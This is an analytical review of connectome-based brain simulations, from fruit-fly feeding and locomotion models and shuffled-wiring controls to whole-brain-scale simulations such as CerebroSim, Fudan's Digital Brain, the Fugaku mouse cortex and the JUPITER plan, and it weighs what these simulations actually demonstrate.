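The first strong evidence for Seung's side came from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome. All were leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with identical properties. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used this to decide whether the neuron excited or inhibited its targets. Each spike changed the input g to a receiving neuron by

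Δg = ± n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses from the sender to the receiver. The input faded with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage followed it with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fired at 7 millivolts above rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The team adjusted only the 0.275, took all the other values from earlier experiments and models, and did not train the network on anything. They set the 0.275 using the fly's feeding reflex, in which a hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The team chose a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

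They then tested it on 106 types of neuron in the part of the brain that controls feeding. In the simulation, they made each type fire 50 times a second and checked whether MN9 responded. They also bred flies in which light switched on one of these types, shone a light on ten flies for each type, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that switching on 11 of the types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

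The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. That figure overstates the model's predictive skill, because most of these neurons have no effect on the proboscis and answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 were correct, and a random pick of 11 types would probably have included only one or two that extended the proboscis. But the model missed 4 of the 14 types that did, and it gave five more false positives when the team made each type fire 200 times a second.

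Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding the proboscis screen. Some of the correct predictions were new. For example, the model predicted that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons, would weakly suppress feeding, whereas researchers had thought they attracted flies to food. Activating these neurons in live flies reduced the response to dilute sugar but did not stop flies from responding to concentrated sugar.

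The model was also tested on two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, which make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same neuron, one that helps to trigger grooming. The model predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed it. The synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would. Predicting the difference required the rest of the wiring, because in the simulation three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's effect.

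To test whether the model depended on the actual weights, the team shuffled them at random, keeping the same set of values. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights. The shuffled networks had the same number of neurons, so matching the neuron count is not enough to reproduce behavior, at least for this reflex.

The comparison was not entirely fair, because the team had set the free parameter on this same pathway using the real weights, and a shuffled network might have needed a different value. But the model did not need a very precise setting, since its predictions were still 85 to 88 per cent accurate when the team raised or lowered the parameter by 30 per cent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Minnick and colleagues repeated the sugar test on a map of a different fly, with the same parameter. MN9 responded with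 the real wiring when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, but it never responded in the rewired control.

### What the fly model got wrong

Several of the failures involved neurons that inhibit others. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In live flies, a neuron type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, even though it is probably inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by shutting off another inhibitory neuron, which normally holds back the feeding circuit, but in the simulation that second neuron was already silent.

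Another neuron type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but appeared unimportant in the model. The team suspected that it acts through neuropeptides. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This supports the suspicion and suggests that signals outside the synapses matter in flies as well as worms.

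The model also leaves out hunger, the shapes of neurons, and electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between cells. It has to treat the chemical glutamate as always inhibitory, although in flies it can also excite neurons. When the team made glutamate excitatory instead, keeping the same neurons and synapses, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-positive rate in the proboscis screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

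### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

Philip Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In early March 2026 a co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, posted a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and eating. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The posts got millions of views. The foundation supports research on brain emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain's internal workings in a computer.

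A few days later the company published a more modest account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The engineers had combined the 2024 brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Sugar or virtual dust on the body activated the matching sensory neurons.
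2. The brain model calculated how the activity spread.
3. The firing of a few output neurons set the commands for turning, walking forwards, grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, converted those commands into movements.

A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body. Eon used a few of them in its simulation, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affected movement. They compared this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals. Activity in the visual system was "decorative" and had little influence on what the simulated fly did. The simulated fly could not learn and had no hunger, and the company wrote that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone could produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

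The Carboncopies Foundation argued that the walking and grooming came from routines in the body, which the brain model only switched on and off. It also said that a simple scene, with one obvious thing to do at a time, could hide a brain model's errors. Srinivas Turaga, who builds fly models at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. Shiu largely conceded the point, saying that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin.

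The critics are right about the walking, because a circuit in the nerve cord generates a fly's walking rhythm and Eon did not simulate the cord. There is better evidence for the brain model's role in starting feeding and grooming, because the 2024 experiments tested those same pathways in live flies. To test the rest, Eon could shuffle the simulated fly's wiring and see whether it still finds the food.

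### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon's announcement with a deliberately absurd model. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network linked the worm's motor neurons to the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning to match the recorded movements of walking flies, and left the worm's wiring unchanged.

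The simulation that Brunton and her colleagues called a "digital sphinx" walked realistically, with joint movements and leg coordination like a fly's. Worms have no legs, and more neurons control a fly's legs than a worm has in its body. Brunton and her colleagues concluded that they could learn nothing about either animal from the sphinx. The worm's network only had to produce activity varied enough for the trained network to turn into steps, and the researchers expected a randomly connected network to do just as well.

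They did not report testing one, but the sphinx still supports their point, because the worm's wiring cannot have contained instructions for walking like a fly. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a simulated brain is realistic if a trained network connects the brain to the body. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the work pointed to an important control for others, which is to check whether a randomly connected "connectome" could produce the same behaviour.

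The sphinx also does not show that 302 neurons are enough for walking, because the trained network produced much of the walking. A fair count of the system's parts would include that network.

### Untrained wiring in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues avoided the sphinx's problem by not training any part of their model. They used a connectome that covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and gave every neuron the values from the 2024 model. Their network has 172,433 units, including 6,404 cells that the map labels as something other than neurons. These are mostly supporting cells called glia and have only 0.07 per cent of the outgoing synapses.

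The team first tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, using criteria it had written down in advance. The controls kept each neuron's number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory sign, but changed its partners. Seven of the 15 pathways worked as expected with the real wiring and failed in the controls. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's incoming synapses.

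One failure was the fly's emergency take-off. The neuron that triggers it makes only 13 ordinary synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, and the simulated signal did not get through. Electrical synapses also connect the two cells in a living fly, but the connectome leaves them out. When the team added the equivalent of 104 ordinary synapses on each side, the signal got through.

The team then put the network in a simulated body and released it among walls and odour sources. Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas with 32 sources in all. With the real wiring they reached 95 per cent of the sources, and with the rewired control 18 per cent. Random wandering would have reached about 7 per cent. When the team replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, with no input from its senses, the fly reached 2 per cent of the sources.

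The two networks had the same counts but produced very different results. The wiring did less of the steering than this difference suggests, because a hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn. The network supplied only one number to the rule, which set how strongly the fly approached or avoided the odour. This number averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 in the control. When the team fixed it at 1.44 in a simpler arena with three sources, the rewired flies reached an average of 2.55 sources, up from almost none. The real wiring therefore made the fly approach the odour, but the rule determined which way it turned.

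Learning also changed the number of flies that reached the source. The team added a rule that weakened certain synapses whenever the fly received a simulated punishment. All 20 flies had reached the source before, but none did after meeting the odour together with the punishment. Their neurons and synapses were the same, and only the strengths of the synapses had changed. But punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, because about two-thirds of the cells that should represent odours were firing all the time. In living flies, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of them. The learning became specific to the odour only after the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

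When Minnick and colleagues removed a random fifth of the fly's neurons, it still reached 2.5 of 3 sources on average. It reached none when they removed only the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses, mostly because its legs almost stopped moving. For this behaviour, which neurons were present mattered far more than how many.

A simpler study of a fly larva suggests that the exact wiring affects how far activity spreads from a few input neurons more than it affects the strength of the overall response. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) compared a network of 2,825 neurons with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of connections and total output strength. By several measures, the overall response was about the same. For example, the ratio of the strongest immediate amplification to the long-run amplification was 1.325 for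 the real wiring and 1.309 for the rewired versions. But when only a few input neurons were active, activity stayed within a fifth of the neurons in the real network and spread to two-thirds of the neurons in the rewired ones. This fits the feeding results, because a reflex depends on signals reaching some neurons and not others. However, the larva model has no body, so it doesn't test behaviour directly.

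### Trained networks and their shuffled controls

Researchers who train their networks disagree about whether the fly's wiring helps:

| Task | What training changed | Real wiring | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning sharply while walking | Input and output networks, and settings for each neuron | 8.3 degrees of error | 13.6 degrees |
| Adding two numbers | The strength of every connection | 92.8 per cent correct | 67.9 per cent |
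| Detecting which way an edge moves | 734 shared values and an output layer | Error of 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Telling circles from stars | Connection strengths, up to the measured synapse count | 64 per cent correct | 70 per cent |

The walking result comes from Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their shuffled network could also walk, but less accurately. A completely random network with the same number of neurons and connections could walk straight but lost its heading in the sharpest turns, with an average error of 125 degrees. Only the network with the fly's real wiring had measured connection strengths, but the team reports that it still performed better than the controls when they removed those strengths.

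Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, kept only the pattern of connections from a male fly's map and trained the strengths of all 25.6 million. One task was adding numbers such as 38 and 45, which no fly can do, so the study tests the wiring as a starting point for learning rather than as a model of the animal. Another task was matching descriptions to the order of two simulated touches. On that task, the fly's wiring scored 62 per cent, a shuffled version scored 44, and an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters but far fewer units scored 9. Parameter count was therefore a poor predictor of the score. The evidence on addition is thinner, because the team ran the real wiring only four times, and the weakest run scored 79 per cent.

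The moving-edge study, Dhiman's *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), seems to contradict both. It first found a large advantage for the fly's wiring, but the fly-wired network and the comparison network had both started with values already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random values instead, the advantage disappeared. The first comparison was therefore unfair, and other researchers should check for the same mistake.

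Dhiman's result is much weaker evidence that the wiring makes no difference. Dhiman measured the networks after only 5 and 10 training steps. The networks had to give the direction of movement as two coordinates, and if the error is averaged over both, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would score 0.5. Both networks scored slightly worse than that after five steps, so they had probably learned almost nothing. Dhiman also shuffled the wiring only lightly, making 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections. That left at least two-thirds of the original connections in place, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in the shuffling by Cho and colleagues.

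### When shuffling improves the network

In the shape task in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026), freely rewired networks outperformed the fly's real wiring. Activity had only three steps to get from the eye to the neurons that gave the answer. Free rewiring creates many long connections, so in those networks activity reached nearly every neuron by the second step. The real wiring outperformed only the shuffled networks that also kept the original connection lengths.

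The team concludes that the fly's wiring is more accurate for the same total length of wiring. Their results only partly support this, because a freely rewired network pruned to that length also beat the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring does look good for a network made mostly of short connections. Short connections leave an animal with less nerve fibre to grow and feed, but a computer simulation gets no such benefit.

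Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found that shuffling can also help by accidentally connecting smell neurons directly to motor neurons. Park let simulated foragers evolve for 600 generations, some with a simplified fly connectome and others with shuffled versions, and the shuffled ones finished ahead. Their direct connections carried more than 10 per cent of the smell neurons' output, compared with 0.012 per cent in the fly's wiring.

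When Park shuffled only the connections in between, the average difference at the end fell within a margin set beforehand as too small to count. Rewiring the connectome to add shortcuts made its foragers fitter in all ten repetitions. The fly's wiring was a disadvantage in this world, where reacting quickly to smell helped. The disadvantage appeared only late in the evolution. Park found no detectable difference in average fitness over the whole run, which was the main measure registered in advance.

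A shuffled control can also mix up two effects, because shuffling usually changes both which parts connect and which connections are strong. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) separated these effects using networks built from maps of the human brain, with 83 large regions instead of individual neurons. They trained only the output layer. In 200 adults, the placement of the strong connections accounted for between 28 and 75 per cent of the wiring's apparent advantage, depending on the method of shuffling. An artificial network with the same size and connection strengths, but not based on a brain, performed as well as the brain-based networks or better.

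Churchland and colleagues also trained only the output layer of their worm network. Versions that scored higher for memory and similar abilities tended to be more sensitive to the experimenters' settings, while the worm's own wiring was relatively stable. Part of the difference arose because a standard step that rescales each network before testing strengthened the connections more in some versions than in others.

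### Measured wiring or training

These results would be consistent if an untrained model works because of its measured weights, while a trained model can work because of its training. The claim about untrained models fits the fly models well, since neither the 2024 brain model nor Minnick's was trained and both did far worse after shuffling. But the researchers also supplied part of each model. Shiu's team set one parameter, and Minnick's wrote a steering rule. "Measured weights" is also slightly too narrow, because Minnick's control changed each neuron's partners as well as the strength of its influence on them.

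The sphinx and a study of the fly's internal compass support the second half. The compass is a circuit of about 400 neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks with the compass wiring to remember a direction, and most did so to within 1.6 degrees. Networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring stored the direction in a more distorted form but still learned to hold it, so training could evidently make up for the loss of the original wiring.

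The trained networks were also fragile. When Yad and Nabila changed every weight by 1 per cent, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they moved the trained settings to another fly's wiring, the network did no better than chance. The settings worked poorly even on a second version of the same fly's map, which differed only in how software had filtered out weak connections. The untrained feeding model, by contrast, remained accurate after a 30 per cent change in synapse strength. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, since holding a direction in memory needs unusually precise weights. But this contrast would be expected if training had fitted the compass networks to details of one map.

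Training does not always replace what the wiring contributes. Jin's and Cho's teams trained the real and shuffled networks in the same way, and the real wiring still did better. Cho's team had discarded the measured connection strengths, so the real wiring's advantage there must have come from the pattern of connections. In the shape and foraging tasks, some of the shuffled networks did better after the same kind of training or evolution. Whether a fly's wiring helps a trained network seems to depend on the task and on what the shuffle preserves.

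A direct test would run the same connectome and the same shuffled controls on one task, before and after training. Correig-Fraga and colleagues came close with a simpler task, telling blue circles from yellow ones. The network with the fly's wiring was 92 per cent accurate before training, and after training the real and shuffled networks were all nearly perfect. They did not report the shuffled networks' scores before training. If those were close to chance, 50 per cent, training would have erased a large difference that came from the wiring.

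## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have wiring maps for worms and flies but not for a human brain, so a team simulating one has to fill in nearly all the connections by rule, with brain scans as a guide. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2021 a Japanese group had simulated a network the size of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, about 416 times slower than real time. Two teams have since matched the neuron count of the whole brain, and others have aimed for more detail or more connections.

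| Simulation | Type of neuron | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024), whole human brain | Point neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 560 |
| Fugaku (2025), mouse cortex | Detailed, with branches | 9 million | 26 billion | about 2,900 |
| JUPITER (projected in 2025), human cortex | Point neurons | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 |
| CerebroSim (2026), whole human brain | Point neurons | 86 billion | 100 trillion | about 1,160 |

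### CerebroSim

In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation run on 18,432 nodes (separate computers working together) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. The simulation had as many neurons as a human brain but fewer synapses than IBM's 2012 network.

The team started from brain scans divided into 19,968 small blocks, or voxels, and gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, which an ordinary MRI scan shows. The cortex got about 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels, and the rest of the brain got about 70 billion in 1,536. There are exactly as many cortical voxels as computer nodes, so the team probably divided the brain to suit the computer.

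Diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres, gave a rough strength D for the link between any two voxels. The team turned these strengths into odds of connection by dividing each one by the total for the sending voxel:

pᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ / Σₖ Dᵢₖ

If a voxel's links to three others have strengths of 30, 15 and 5, the odds are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The program chooses at random which individual neurons connect. It also draws the strength and delay of every synapse at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and neither changes afterwards. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought biologists knew too little to set its values for a whole brain. In a simulation of the fly brain, the feeding reflex almost always failed when researchers shuffled the connection strengths, so random strengths are a serious limitation if human brains are anything like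 the fly's.

Feng and colleagues show activity from only 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, in a part of the cortex that handles touch. These neurons fire steadily in the normal condition, while in the epileptic condition the excitatory ones fire in irregular clusters. The team does not explain what they changed to make the network epileptic, and they compare neither pattern with recordings from people. The network had no task or body. The team also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals from brain scanners, which they consider a promising subject for research.

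Most of the team's work went into making the computer handle spikes efficiently. The average message between processors was only 357 bytes, too small to use the computer's network well, so CerebroSim bundles messages that are going the same way. Signals take an average of 76 time steps to travel along the simulated nerve fibres, so the program can send most spikes in the background while the processors calculate. The program ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than with standard communication methods. When the team quadrupled the number of nodes to 18,432, the simulation ran about 3.8 times as fast. These advances in computing don't show that the simulated network behaves like a brain.

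### Synapses regenerated from a seed

Storing 100 trillion synapses would take 1,600 terabytes at the 16 bytes per synapse that IBM used. CerebroSim can avoid storing them by recomputing them whenever a neuron fires, as Izhikevich's program almost certainly did in 2005.

The method relies on a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. A neuron with seed 7 would therefore connect to neurons 6, 1, 8 and 11 every time it fired, even though the simulation stores no list of its connections. CerebroSim calculates each seed from the identity of the sending neuron, the group of connections and a few other numbers, then uses the seed to generate the connections' targets, strengths and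 delays.

In a test on 144 nodes that simulated 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. Synapses of this kind cannot change through learning, because the computer would have to store any change.

The synapses can be regenerated because they contain no individually measured information. The 19,968 voxels have about 400 million possible links (19,968²), so the scans supply at most that many connection strengths. Each strength applies to about 250,000 synapses on average. At four bytes each, the strengths would take up 1.6 gigabytes, a millionth of the space needed to store the synapses.

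The real number of measurements must be smaller. Diffusion MRI cannot show which way signals travel, so a link from A to B and one from B to A come from a single measurement. Many pairs of voxels also have no detectable link. In the Digital Brain, which uses similar scans, only 0.72 per cent of pairs have one. At that rate, CerebroSim would have about 3 million links, one for every 35 million synapses. The female fly's wiring map has almost as many links, 2.7 million, and each joins two particular neurons. CerebroSim therefore represents far less of any particular brain than its 100 trillion synapses suggest.

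### The Digital Brain and one man's scans

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai used more data from a living brain. For *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Lu, Du and colleagues scanned the brain of a co-author, Jianfeng Feng, and used the scans to build a network of 86 billion point neurons. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics chips, depending on how often the neurons fired.

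The simulation's published count of 47.8 trillion synapses may be too high by a factor of two. The team gave each neuron in the cortex 1,000 incoming connections and each one in the cerebellum 100. That comes to about 24 trillion for the whole brain, almost exactly half the published figure. The team may have counted each connection twice because each uses two kinds of receptor, one fast and one slow.

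Unlike the CerebroSim team, the Fudan team fitted its model to recorded brain activity. The recordings came from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. The team used standard equations to convert the simulated firing in each voxel into a blood-oxygen signal and compared it with the scanner's signal. It then adjusted the synapse strengths to reduce the difference, and kept doing so as the recording went on.

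The team did this fitting on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. For the full network, it drew new synapse strengths from the distributions found in the smaller one, so the full network's size played no part in the fit.

At rest, the fitted signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the measured ones after the team shifted them by 1.6 seconds, the delay that gave the highest correlation. This shows that the method can make a network follow a recording, but not that the model can predict one, because the same recording guided the fit.

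The visual task was a better test. Feng looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The team fitted the input to the model's main visual area until the activity there matched his, then left the rest of the model at its resting settings and watched how the signal spread. The correlation between the model's activity and his averaged 0.53 across the brain, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem.

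The correlation of 0.53 is some evidence for the model, since most of the simulated brain was not fitted to the task. But the model was given the visual area's response and never processed a picture itself. The match was also closer in regions with more connections to that area (a correlation of 0.68 across regions), which suggests that the map of connections explains much of the match. A far simpler model, with no neurons, that spread the visual signal along the same map might do as well, and the team does not report trying one.

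Lu and colleagues also predicted Feng's ratings. They trained a formula on his real brain activity and applied it to the simulated activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which means they account for about a third of the variation. With only 30 pictures, the usual confidence interval for the true correlation is about 0.27 to 0.77, much wider than the team's range of 0.44 to 0.69.

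The conversion from neural activity to blood oxygen is another weak point. *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) noted that nobody had yet established how the activity of individual neurons produces the fMRI signal, though the physics of how it produces electrical recordings was well understood. A simulation could therefore match fMRI data well even if its neural activity were wrong. Lu and colleagues accept that matching fMRI does little to establish their model's value for neuroscience.

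### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team reported a much smaller network of much more detailed neurons. It represents a mouse's cortex, with 86 connected regions, and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, as Markram's Blue Brain did. It ran at most 32 times slower than real time on nearly all of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, according to GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, a partner in the project, said that models of this kind often run thousands of times slower.

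The model's cell types and the connections between its regions come from the Allen Institute's databases, and its neuron count is close to the real one. Its synapse count is under a third of the 89 billion estimated for a mouse's neocortex. The model has only crude sensory input, and it lacks plasticity and the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole brain regions.

The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which co-led the work, wrote that the model "simulates both form and function". The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the function simulated so far as resting activity. Arkhipov was more cautious, telling GeekWire that the result was about technical feasibility and that a working simulation could still be incomplete or wrong.

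Experience with a smaller model supports him. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulation of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons so that the edge would not distort the activity. Its builders set the numbers and types of cells from anatomical data. Other researchers found that its pattern of electrical currents was inconsistent with recordings from mice. The match improved only after they adjusted the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. The cortex-wide model is about 40 times larger, and far more of its connections could be wrong.

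### The plan for JUPITER

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany want to simulate the human cortex on JUPITER, one of the fastest computers in Europe. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had already shown that JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) gives those numbers only as a projection.

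Their largest actual run used 1,024 graphics chips on a different computer, Leonardo in Italy. Based on the figures for each chip, it had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, roughly 1 per cent of the projected neurons and 3 per cent of the projected synapses. For larger networks, the team built only a few chips' shares of the network to measure the time and memory this took, and did not simulate any spikes.

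The network on Leonardo had one excitatory and one inhibitory population, with random connections possible between any two neurons, and was not a model of any brain. The team also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. They compared the model's spikes with those from an earlier version of their own software, which is a sensible way to find programming errors but does not test whether the model behaves like a macaque's cortex.

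### Whether a model has to be full size

The modellers' best argument for simulating large networks is that a small network can behave differently from a large one. Van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2014) worked out when a modeller can shrink a network without changing its activity, in *Scalability of asynchronous networks*.

Suppose each neuron has K incoming synapses of strength J. Cutting K reduces the input, and the modeller can restore the average firing rate by making the remaining synapses stronger or adding input from outside. It is harder to preserve correlations, the tendency of neurons to fire more or less together. How these correlations rise and fade over time depends on the effect that neurons have on one another, which is roughly proportional to

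J × K

So if the modeller halves K, J has to double. But the random fluctuation that these synapses cause in a neuron's input is proportional to

J² × K

which also doubles. To keep the total fluctuation the same, the modeller has to reduce the fluctuation in the input from outside the network. If the network's own synapses cause 40 per cent of the fluctuation and outside input causes 60, halving K changes the split to 80 and 20. Cutting K to 40 per cent of its original value leaves nothing outside to reduce, and any further cut changes the activity.

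Van Albada and colleagues also enlarged a network from 10,000 neurons to 50,000 using a different rule, adjusting J by the square root of K, which is a common choice. The larger network fired in strong waves that the original did not have. When J was adjusted in proportion to 1/K, the pattern of correlations stayed the same. The size of correlations is also inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so a network with a tenth of the neurons has correlations about ten times as large, even if everything else is right.

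This is solid evidence that shrinking a model can distort it, which matters because electrical recordings and some kinds of learning depend on correlations. It does not show that a model needs 86 billion neurons. Each cortical neuron has around 10,000 synapses and connects to about one in ten of its neighbours, so a piece of cortex must contain about 100,000 neurons for most synapses to have realistic partners. A Jülich model of one hemisphere of the human cortex has only 3.5 million neurons but 42 billion synapses, or 12,000 per neuron. According to EBRAINS, the research platform that grew out of the Human Brain Project, the effect of a single extra spike spreads through this model almost as fast as the delays between neurons allow.

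The argument counts against even the two whole-brain models, which kept the number of neurons but cut the number of synapses per neuron. Lu and colleagues cite van Albada's result as a reason for caution about their own model, whose cortical neurons have 1,000 synapses each, while real ones may have 10,000. The JUPITER plan is closer to the real number, with 5,000.

### Do larger networks match the brain better?

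Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work and was one of van Albada's co-authors, made the bolder claim to *New Scientist* that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Tangermann.

The Fudan group ran the most direct test. In *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built versions of their model with between 50 million and 20 billion neurons, leaving out the cerebellum. They fitted only the thalamus to a resting scan and measured how well the rest of the simulated brain matched the scan. The match improved with more neurons and more synapses per neuron, then levelled off. With 20 billion neurons, the average correlation was 0.624.

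Averaging probably explains part of this improvement. An fMRI signal reflects the combined activity of all the neurons in a voxel. A voxel contains about 3,000 neurons when the model has 50 million and about 600,000 when it has 10 billion, so random variation between neurons cancels out much better in the larger model. The researchers accept that averaging may explain some of the improvement, but argue that it cannot explain all of it because the match also improved in regions they had not fitted. This argument is weak, since noise averages out in those regions too. They could settle the question by running a small network many times with different random seeds, averaging the results and comparing them with a single run of the large network.

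The choice of regions to fit also mattered more than size. With 1 billion neurons, fitting the thalamus alone gave a correlation of 0.488, and fitting it together with four other regions that carry signals about the state of the body gave 0.668. The second result was higher than that of the network with 20 billion neurons, though the comparison slightly favors the smaller network because more of its regions had been fitted directly. Wiring mattered too, since the match at rest got worse when the team replaced long connections with local ones without changing the network's size.

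One of their results looks like a change in kind. Bursts of activity followed a power law, in which small bursts are common and large ones rare in a fixed proportion, only in networks of 1 billion neurons or more. Some neuroscientists think this pattern is a sign of a brain working efficiently. But the fit covered only bursts of sizes 2 to 12, a very narrow range for identifying a power law. A different pattern of bursts is also not a new ability. The large versions of these networks did nothing that the small versions could not do, except match a scan more closely.

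Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who helped develop regenerated synapses for graphics chips, told *New Scientist* that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "we can't make simulations of the brain". Diesmann could accept that and still want the larger computer. In their paper, Einevoll, Diesmann and colleagues distinguish the simulator, a program that can run many models, from any particular model. They compare simulators to calculus, which Newton needed to test his law of gravity but which was not itself a theory of gravity. They wrote that the first large models could only be "plausible skeleton models", to be improved by comparing them with experiments.

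That is a good reason to build software that can handle large networks. On this view, a full-size run tests the software, and its neuron count measures how large a hypothesized network the software can run. It is not evidence that the simulated network resembles a brain.

### Research on disease

Researchers hope to use all three of the simulations that have run at their announced size to study disease. Feng and colleagues mention epilepsy, neurodegeneration and, eventually, drug screening. The University of Electro-Communications mentions Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. So far, the only evidence for CerebroSim is the one pair of firing patterns, and the only evidence for the mouse cortex simulation is that it runs.

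The Fudan group has gone a little further by deliberately cutting connections in its model. When Lu, Zeng and colleagues disconnected the main visual area from the two pathways that process what a person sees, the match between the model's hippocampus and Feng's fell from 0.493 to 0.408. Cutting connections to the motor areas hardly changed it. This shows that the model uses its visual connections in a reasonable way. But the team compared the damaged model with Feng, who is healthy. To show that the model can predict the effects of an injury, the team would have to compare it with a patient who has the same damage.

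The brain models closest to use in hospitals are much less detailed than simulations of individual neurons. The Human Brain Project's epilepsy trial relies on The Virtual Brain, software that usually uses a few equations to describe the average activity of each brain region. Researchers can fit such a model to one patient's recordings because it has few unknown values. A model with 86 billion neurons would have to give better results for the same patients to justify its cost.

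### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

Stanford's Digital Brain Project (November 2026) shares a name with the Fudan model, but it aims to predict brain activity from recordings rather than to match a neuron count. Researchers can test such a model on recordings that they kept out of its training, and a smaller model that predicts them better is the better model. Good predictions would not prove that the model works as a brain does, because a trained network can reach the right answer in a different way. But the predictions would have to be right about particular brains at particular moments, and nobody has yet tested CerebroSim this way.
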